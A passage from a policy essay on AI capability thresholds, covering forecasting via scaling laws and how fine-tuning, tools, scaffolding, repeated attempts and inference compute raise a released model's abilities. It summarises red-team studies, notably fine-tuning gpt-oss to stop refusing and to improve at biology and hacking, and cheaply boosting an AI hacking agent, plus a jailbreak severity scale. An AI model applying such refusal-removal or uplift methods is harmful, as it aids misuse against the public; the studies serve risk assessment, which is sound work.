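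Cases of a developer reclassifying a model already on sale are harder to find. OpenAI has usually given new classifications to new products. Its ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, belongs to the same family as the earlier o3 model but adds a browser and a terminal for running code, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI rated the agent High but had released o3 some months earlier without that rating.

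Something similar happened in cybersecurity. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each *new* model could reach the High level. It first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026), and did the same for a general-purpose model a month later (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

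Developers replace their models so often that it is convenient to wait until the next launch to change a classification. Waiting is tolerable if customers move to the new model and the developer withdraws the old one. If the old one stays available with weaker safeguards, people who want to misuse it can keep using it.

### Uncertainty, silence and dependence

Businesses can reasonably object that they can't plan around a model that might suddenly lose half its functions. Developers can object that a model may be very expensive to train, yet a finding that it is safe enough to sell could last only until someone publishes a new technique. After the Fable 5 order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check AI users' nationality, a need few of them can have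 expected a week earlier.

Regulators can't rule out surprises about a model's abilities, but they can make their response more predictable. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the original letter gave no specific details of the concern. Afterwards, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Severity would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use a similar scale to decide whether a problem found after release calls for an immediate shutdown or whether the provider should get a few weeks to fix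 it.

The objection about incentives is harder to answer. Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its earlier case has failed, and a company that doesn't look for such grounds is less likely to have them. Regulators also can't simply trust companies to keep looking. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, accuses all three leading developers of weakening or sidestepping their own safety promises in the past two years.

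Outsiders are the best remedy, because they gain from finding what the company missed. Amazon's researchers, not Anthropic's, wrote the report on Fable 5, and Anthropic has since opened a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks. But a developer will welcome outside scrutiny less if every report could lead to a sudden shutdown. To learn about problems early, regulators should punish a company more for hiding a problem than for having one.

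Dependence on a widely used model may be the most serious difficulty, because it grows while regulators and developers wait for better evidence. Once hospitals and banks rely on a model in their daily work, withdrawing it can do harm, so a regulator may hesitate even when the evidence is good. The Fable 5 order, for example, also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend computer networks.

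Regulators could at least find out how widespread the dependence is. Stein and Dunlop point out that Britain's statistics office regularly receives anonymised payment data from card companies, and they think AI companies could share information about where customers use their models. They also suggest that regulators could label a model as having systemic risk under the AI Act if it is built extensively into critical industries. Its provider would then come under closer supervision before an emergency.

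Providers can also make withdrawal less disruptive by keeping a fallback. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Critical users could ask for the same arrangement in their contracts, with a second model already tested in their systems. A provider can also delay dependence on a new model by initially limiting who can use it. In June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers that the administration had approved, though it told the Associated Press that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

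## Can a crossing be foreseen from a training plan?

Late findings are hard to act on, because people come to depend on a model and nobody can recall open weights. Deciding early avoids these problems only if a developer can tell from the training plan what the model will be able to do.

A developer can nearly always foresee how much compute it will use, since it chooses the amount. It can often foresee roughly how good the model will be in general, but predicting whether the model will have a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, is much harder.

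### How scaling laws work

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its "loss" measures how badly it does this. To calculate the loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results over a large sample of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3. At 20%, its loss would be 1.6.

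Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more compute. The usual formula is a power law:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The developer estimates a, b and c from small training runs. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain no matter how large the run was, because no model can predict text perfectly.

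Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and their losses are 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.20 and the next by 0.16, which is 80% as much. If this pattern continues, two more tenfold increases will lower the loss by about 0.13 and 0.10. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a loss of about 2.11, and the developer can predict this from runs that used about a hundredth as much compute in total.

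OpenAI did this for GPT-4 over a much wider range. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to accurately predict its final loss on a collection of internal code. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results.

OpenAI also forecast a practical skill, GPT-4's ability to write short Python programs that solve problems in a test called HumanEval. It sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

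But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because its method couldn't estimate very low success rates. The method needed problems that every small model could solve at least once in many attempts. This seriously limits its use for capability thresholds, because a developer whose small models always fail at a dangerous task has no trend to extrapolate.

### Why loss can fall smoothly while an ability jumps

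Many dangerous tasks have a lot of steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and successively larger models get each step right 80%, 90%, 95% and 98% of the time. Their chances of finishing the whole task are about 1%, 12%, 36% and 67%. Someone who tested only the whole task would see models go from almost always failing to usually succeeding, and would miss the ample warning that tests of single steps would have given.

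Multiple-choice tests can be unpredictable for a different reason. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 4% and the most likely wrong option 3%, with the rest spread over other words. A larger model might give them 10% and 12%. The larger model would be better at predicting the right answer but would get the question wrong, because the wrong option's probability rose even more.

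Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they checked how closely a model's result tracked its training compute. On one set of science questions, the probability of the right answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they compared this probability with those of the wrong options, and it fell further when they scored answers only as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The models were small by current standards.

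Researchers disagree about how often this spoils a forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. In the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, moved erratically or showed no trend. Small changes in method, such as measuring loss on a different collection of text, could change which training data looked better. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula predicts benchmark accuracy well from training compute.

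Part of the explanation may be how much the researchers varied at once. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models with the same pre-training data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if their size and design differ. A developer that plans a larger version of its last model, with the same data, is therefore in a good position to forecast its abilities. Forecasting is harder when the developer has just added a large collection of biology papers, which is when a forecast about biological weapons would matter most.

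### General ability is easier to forecast

Forecasters can also learn from models that other people have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the test scores of 77 models from 21 families. A single number, which they interpret as general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within each family, this number rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

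S ≈ θ log(C) + ν

S is general ability, while θ and ν describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into ability. As general ability rises, success on harder tasks follows an S-shaped curve. Ruan and colleagues fitted this curve using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

This prediction used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, so the model already had to exist. To forecast from a training plan, a developer would need to estimate θ and ν from smaller models trained the same way. The method seems most useful partway through development, when testers can run cheap tests but not yet the full set of expensive ones.

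In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 model versions. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed for a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether this ceiling still held for models released in the following months. It held well on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding it because developers were getting more out of the same compute.

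This supports using compute to estimate the best a model could do in some subjects. But Zhang and colleagues checked their ceilings only at amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered, and a developer about to start the largest training run in history needs an estimate for an amount nobody has tried.

### Warnings from partly trained models

Once training begins, a developer can test the unfinished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes a method that uses small models to predict whether an ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That range is useful, but a company that plans to use ten times as much compute as it did for its last model couldn't use the method to predict the final result from that last model. If the method worked equally well on unfinished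 versions of the new model, the company could start to forecast the final result a quarter of the way through training.

The survey also reports that abilities generally emerge at similar stages when researchers repeat a training run, though some runs differ a lot. An earlier run with the same recipe may therefore help a developer decide when to test.

Researchers can sometimes predict an ability from changes inside a model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined saved versions of five sets of small public models for the ability to continue a repeated sequence. One internal component that this ability depends on had already developed in the last saved version before the ability appeared. But copying a sequence is one of the few skills whose mechanism researchers understand well, and nobody has found a component that reliably develops shortly before a model can plan a cyberattack.

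Another way to forecast danger is to start from ordinary test scores. The most direct evidence of novice uplift comes from trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model, but these can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes estimating uplift with a formula of the form

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the uplift, each B is a score on a public benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers fit to the results of past trials. They would then run a new trial as a spot check, or when the estimated uplift exceeded a set level. A developer could in principle put forecast benchmark scores into the formula before training. The errors would add up, however, since the scores and the weights would both be uncertain, and past trials covered weaker models.

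### How forecasts have turned out

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicts how well the best AI agents will perform by specific dates. The paper first tests six forecasting methods on older data. The two most accurate methods used a model's release date instead of its training compute, probably because the date also reflects improvements in training methods. The best method typically missed by about 8 percentage points, and the best one based on compute missed by about 10 or 11.

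Around the same time, 421 survey respondents, most with some experience in AI, predicted scores for the end of 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, compares their predictions with the results. The figures for Pimpale and colleagues below assume strong elicitation.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
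|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | – | 40% | 41% |

These forecasts are respectable for such a fast-moving field, but the largest error was in hacking, the closest of the four to an ability that regulators worry about. The statistical method's forecast was 16 points too low and the survey's was 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that better elicitation made little difference to Cybench scores, and they thought this was because few people had yet put much effort into it. If they were right, later work on elicitation may explain part of the error.

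In the same survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological, chemical and nuclear risk level from medium to high in 2025, and it did. One event doesn't prove that 30% was wrong, but Epoch AI concludes from the forecasters' explanations that they underestimated how much models could help non-experts. The forecasters also had to predict both whether OpenAI's models would have the ability and whether the company would be willing to report a higher level.

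Forecasts that reached further into 2026 did worse. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored his own and other people's predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025, he had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters had expected slower progress than Todd did. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

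Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. On a typical benchmark, going from 2% to 4% is about as big an improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, for example, the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The odds of a right answer had gone from 19 to 1 against to about 41 to 1 in favour, a rise of about 60% a month if the growth was steady. At that rate, the score would have gone from 5% to 12% in the first two months, and from 48% to 70% between the sixth and the eighth. Extending the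 first two months' gain in a straight line would have given about 54% after 14 months.

Some forecasts have instead overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, but more accurate than superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions. Company leaders can see unreleased models and the results of small training runs, so it makes sense to give developers the duty to forecast.

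Most of these forecasts were about the best model anyone would have by a certain date. A developer with a duty to notify must predict what its own next model will do. It has better information than outsiders, but a single model can do better or worse than expected in ways that average out across the industry.

### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

Reinforcement learning has made it harder to infer a model's abilities from its training compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord analysed OpenAI's published charts and found that a model's score on a mathematics competition rose from roughly 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much inference compute. OpenAI would have needed about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning to get the same gain.

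Developers began with so little reinforcement learning that they could increase it greatly without adding much to total training compute. In Ord's illustration, it first adds 1% to the compute used for pre-training, and ten times as much adds 10%. If pre-training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 9.09 × 10^24 with the smaller amount and 9.9 × 10^24 with the larger. Both models fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25, though the second may be much better at reasoning.

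Ord expected these low-compute gains to end soon. Once a developer spends as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. A regulator that counts all training compute, as the EU does, would then notice the next big increase.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate rests on a few points read from charts with no numbers on one axis. Better methods can also make reinforcement learning much more efficient. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer method produced more than twice the improvement for the same increase in compute. The rapid progress of 2026 fits this reply better than it fits Ord's suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That progress isn't conclusive evidence,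 though, because some of the gains could have come from longer thinking at inference.

Inference compute is a problem for any forecast based on a training plan, because users decide how much to use. The same amount also achieves more over time. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens of output to score 27% on FrontierMath, while in December a newer one needed about 5 million. A threshold based on ability should therefore specify how much inference compute testers may use. Otherwise a developer could truthfully forecast that its model would stay below the threshold by assuming little inference compute.

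Distillation weakens the link too, though Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and may perform better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. They could be less dangerous than their scores imply.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which is equivalent to pre-training loss, as a shared measure of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of METR, who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than compute alone because much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Developers can also forecast loss well, as they did for GPT-4, so a threshold based on loss would be nearly as foreseeable as one based on FLOP.

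Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, along with their scores on an index of general capability:

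| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o1 and o3, which were trained with much more reinforcement learning, are more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warns that developers could change their loss figures by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

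### A rough filter can still be useful

The case for early decisions doesn't depend on perfect forecasts. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only to select models for closer examination, and it still does this reasonably well. Among the leading models that Pimpale and colleagues studied, pre-training compute accounted for more than 91% of the variation in two measures of general ability.

Suppose developers start 100 large training runs in a year, ten of which will produce dangerous models. A filter flags 30 runs, including nine of those ten. Later tests show that the other 21 flagged models are harmless, so their developers can drop the extra precautions. Regulators get early warning of nine of the ten dangerous models, with a modest amount of unnecessary testing.

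To catch the tenth, regulators could require a short set of automated tests for every model above a much lower compute threshold, and a full assessment of any model that scores unexpectedly well.

They would also have to check the filter regularly. Heim and Koessler thought the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually as training methods improved. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 suggests it can also weaken suddenly, when developers discover a new way to train. A filter that caught nine dangerous models out of ten last year might catch six this year, and regulators would learn this only by testing some of the models it had cleared.

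### Knowing that an ability threshold will be met

The words "becomes known" in the EU's duty to notify are fairly clear as long as the threshold is an amount of compute. If the threshold were an ability, such as solving half of a set of hacking challenges, the Commission would have to decide how sure a company must be before it "knows".

Imagine that a company finishes its training plan on 10 January 2028 and estimates from smaller models that there is a 30% chance of crossing this threshold. On 1 April, tests on a partly trained version raise the estimate to 60%. On 20 May, the nearly finished model solves 55% of the challenges. With two weeks to notify, the deadline would depend on the standard:

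| The company must notify when a crossing is | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A serious possibility (at least 25%) | 24 January |
| More likely than not | 15 April |
| Practically certain | 3 June |

The strictest meaning of "known" gives almost no early warning, because the company has to wait for a test that shows the ability. A low probability seems enough to require notification, since a notice takes little effort and the company can withdraw it. A duty to pause training is much more burdensome, so it would be reasonable to require a higher probability.

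But probabilities are hard to enforce. Two honest teams could estimate probabilities of 20% and 60% from the same plan, and a company that didn't want to notify would have a reason to prefer the lower one. A regulator could instead specify how to make the forecast and how much error to allow for. If forecasts typically miss by about 10 points, a company might have to notify whenever it forecast a score within 20 points of the threshold, which here means 30% or more. That margin would have been just large enough to cover the survey's error on Cybench.

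The company would also need a duty to forecast, because otherwise it could avoid "knowing" anything in advance by not making forecasts. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions of various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If developers had to send such predictions to a regulator, the regulator could compare them with the results and require a larger margin from any company that regularly underestimated its models' capabilities.

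Forecasting would be even harder if the threshold were set relative to the frontier's capabilities. A developer would have to predict how capable other companies' models would be, as well as its own, without seeing its rivals' training plans.

A reassuring forecast, like a reassuring test on an unfinished model, shouldn't exempt a company from later tests. Forecasters find it hardest to predict abilities that smaller models don't have at all, so a low forecast may mean only that they had nothing to extrapolate from.

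## How much fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra computation add after release

Even a perfect forecast of a finished model's abilities would go out of date, because people keep adding to the model after its release. They can make it more capable by training it further, connecting it to tools, writing software that organises its work, collecting many answers and keeping the best one, or letting it work for longer. These gains differ from abilities that the model already had but testers missed, although the two can be hard to tell apart. The size of the gains determines how long anyone can rely on a finding that a model is below a threshold.

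### Compute-equivalent gain

These improvements are hard to compare, since five more points on a mathematics test may be a bigger step than ten more on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore expressed them all in terms of training compute in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to have the same effect.

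To calculate it, researchers test a model trained with compute C, then test it again with the improvement added. They then estimate C′, the compute that a similar model would need to match the second score without the improvement. The gain is

C′ / C

Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and someone then fine-tunes it to use a search engine, with a compute-equivalent gain of five on factual questions. On that task, it now performs like a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. But if the fine-tuning used 1% as much compute as the original training, the model's total training compute has only risen to 4.04 × 10^24 FLOP. If the gain had come from scaffolding, the total wouldn't have changed.

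Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold rise in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold rise. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Some techniques cost nothing in advance but made each answer much more expensive:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off training cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
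| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding that explores several plans | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
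| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, which often compared models that differed in more than the technique being measured. The inventors of a technique may also have chosen tests that favored it. For one combination of techniques in mathematics, a cautious method gave a gain of more than 2,000 and a less cautious one gave 1.2 million, which is hard to believe. A high figure can also mean that extra training compute does little to improve results on that test.

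Gains also vary a lot by task. The model with the calculator and search engine also had a translation tool, but it didn't get significantly better at translation. No one knows how gains combine, so two fivefold gains may together produce much less than a 25-fold gain. The measure doesn't work for tasks that a model can't do at all without scaffolding, such as running a chemistry experiment through laboratory equipment.

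The survey is still a good reason to expect large improvements from small amounts of compute, but it is a worse guide to how much anyone can add to a model today, because developers have since built many of these techniques into their models. Davidson and colleagues already found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models. Reasoning models now learn to work step by step during training. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that on three science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models had gained about as much as they would have from ten times the training compute. A customer who tells such a model to think step by step therefore adds little.

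### Fine-tuning

In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, an engineer collects examples of good work and adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Both take little computation compared with pre-training because the model already has broad knowledge of language, facts and code, and only needs training to apply it to a particular kind of work.

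The first round of fine-tuning can have a large effect. METR (2024) gave several versions of GPT-4 the same simple scaffold and 195 tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering difficult questions. The raw pre-trained version succeeded on about 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, on about 30%. This difference was comparable to the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The results probably exaggerate it somewhat, because METR spent only a day or two trying to get good work out of the raw version.

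But OpenAI did most of that training before releasing anything. The important question after release is what others can add to a model its developer has already trained well.

The most direct attempt to measure how much capability can be added after release is OpenAI's worst-case testing of its open-weight gpt-oss model, which stayed below the company's High level. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an expert attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch. The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

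The biology version's scores rose substantially on many tests. Most of the improvement came from its no longer refusing to answer and from web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

After training on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, the hacking version did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but within the margin of error. It could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Other methods, such as training it on a stronger model's successes, added at most four percentage points. Most of its mistakes had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general skills like these, so training on a few hundred more challenges made little difference.

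Overall, both versions were less capable than o3, which OpenAI had also rated below High. This is good evidence that malicious fine-tuning doesn't automatically make an ordinary model dangerous. But it comes from only one model, released in August 2025 and tested by the company that wanted to release it. Wallace and colleagues admit that they had little training data, used simple scaffolds, and did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. An attacker with a good collection of specialist material might get further. We also can't infer much from this result about a model that starts just below a threshold, because an improvement of three or four points could take it across.

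### Tools

A language model can only produce text, so it relies on other software to use tools. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a line of code, in an agreed format. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is reading, and the model continues from there.

Tools help a model in different ways. A search engine supplies facts that the model never learned or has forgotten. A calculator does the arithmetic that the model does unreliably. A code terminal lets the model act on a computer and, perhaps most importantly, see whether its work succeeded. The model can run a program, read the error message and try again.

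A tool adds little if the model lacks the skill to use it or the task doesn't need it. Wallace and colleagues gave their hacking version a web browser and trained it on challenges where it could browse. It still didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The same tool had improved results in biology a lot, where much depends on finding obscure information. This may partly explain why OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which added a browser, High for biology but not o3.

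### Scaffolding

Simple scaffolding shows the model its task and a record of what has happened so far, asks for the next action, carries it out, adds the result to the record and repeats. More elaborate scaffolding might use one copy of the model to plan, several to propose actions, and others to criticise the proposals. It might also keep notes for the model, because a long job produces more text than the model can read at once.

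METR tried to improve on the simple loop in its GPT-4 experiments by adding tools for browsing, editing files and organising the model's reasoning. In the most sophisticated version, GPT-4 suggested eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, chose the best. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

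METR (2026) later tested whether the companies' own scaffolds could do better. Anthropic and OpenAI had put great effort into Claude Code and Codex and optimised them for their own models. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with the same models in its general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in terms of the time a skilled person would need, that the model could complete at a given success rate.

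Neither company's scaffold was significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code did better in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in only 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes stuck to a bad plan because it had already marked the earlier steps as done. GPT-5 sometimes offered further help when there was no user to respond. This makes some sense, because people mostly use these products interactively, whereas METR's tests left the models to work alone.

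These results support the view that clever scaffolding matters less as models improve, because stronger models plan and check their work without the reminders that weaker models need. The results would be more convincing if METR had used models from late 2026.

The newest results complicate this view. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives models unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores how efficiently they play compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described two problems with the benchmark's standard setup. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead.

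| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The July scores are for the public games, while the September scores, reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are for games that the organisers don't publish.

The adapted setup also cut GPT-5.6 Sol's output tokens to about a sixth, and GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard setup. The difference in scores was greatest when Astra was set to think only briefly before each move. It scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one.

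METR compared good scaffolds with each other, while the ARC-AGI-3 comparison was between a good scaffold and one that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Together, the results suggest that a model needs a few basic things from its scaffold, especially memory, and that further refinements add little. Without those basics, even a strong model can lose most of its score. ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping its standard setup, which lets it compare different companies' models under the same conditions, but someone who wants to misuse a model will pick whichever setup works best.

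### Many attempts

Another way to get more from a model is to ask it again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 92% chance in 50. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't fully independent because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. More attempts also don't help if the chance of success is zero.

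Generating many answers also requires a way to recognise the right one. In programming, a computer can run each program and keep one that passes the tests. In mathematics, a second model can rate the answers, or the most common answer can be chosen. Choosing the most common answer fails when a model makes the same mistake most of the time. Wallace and colleagues found that this method did not improve gpt-oss's scores on one of OpenAI's biology tests.

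Hacking suits this method unusually well, because an attacker can see at once whether an attack has worked. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how much someone could improve an AI hacker on a very small budget. Their team, mostly at Princeton University, used an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters and forbade any help from outside experts or stronger models. They tried five kinds of improvement:

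- more attempts at each challenge
- more steps within each attempt
- instructions that the model rewrote after each failure
- fine-tuning on the model's own successes
- scaffolding that the model redesigned itself.

The model initially solved 58% of a set of challenges from a high-school competition. Using eight hours on a single advanced chip, which cost less than $36, researchers raised its performance by more than 40% relative to that starting point, which would put it above 80%. Rewriting the instructions worked best. Fine-tuning also helped, although the model had only 33 successful attempts to learn from. By contrast, gpt-oss gained almost nothing from a much bigger effort, perhaps because it had less left to learn.

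At half its peak speed, the chip would perform about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP in eight hours, roughly 1/700,000 of the EU's compute threshold. Much of that computation was used to run the model, which doesn't count as training.

The study shows that a model can be improved cheaply, but not that the improved model was dangerous. The challenges were easy, and the model was weak even in 2025. Each extra attempt also helped less than the last, and extra steps within an attempt were often wasted because the model got stuck repeating the same command. Attackers can retry freely only on their own copy of a program, because a live system may lock the account or alert its owner after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate risk assessments for the two situations. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level challenges.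 That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but they would be hard to hide on a network that defenders are watching.

### Inference compute

A person can also let the model work for longer on a single attempt. With more tokens, it can consider more approaches, check its results and recover from mistakes. A summary of its earlier work lets it continue after it has produced more text than it can read at once.

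Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have measured how much this helps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, giving each model five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. They also drew on existing results from two hacking benchmarks. They compared the token budgets that other testers typically use with larger ones:

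| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (working in a code terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
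| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Gains were small on the two software benchmarks because testers already allow large budgets for them. On HealthBench, even a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because the sample had only 12 problems and some models gained far more than others.

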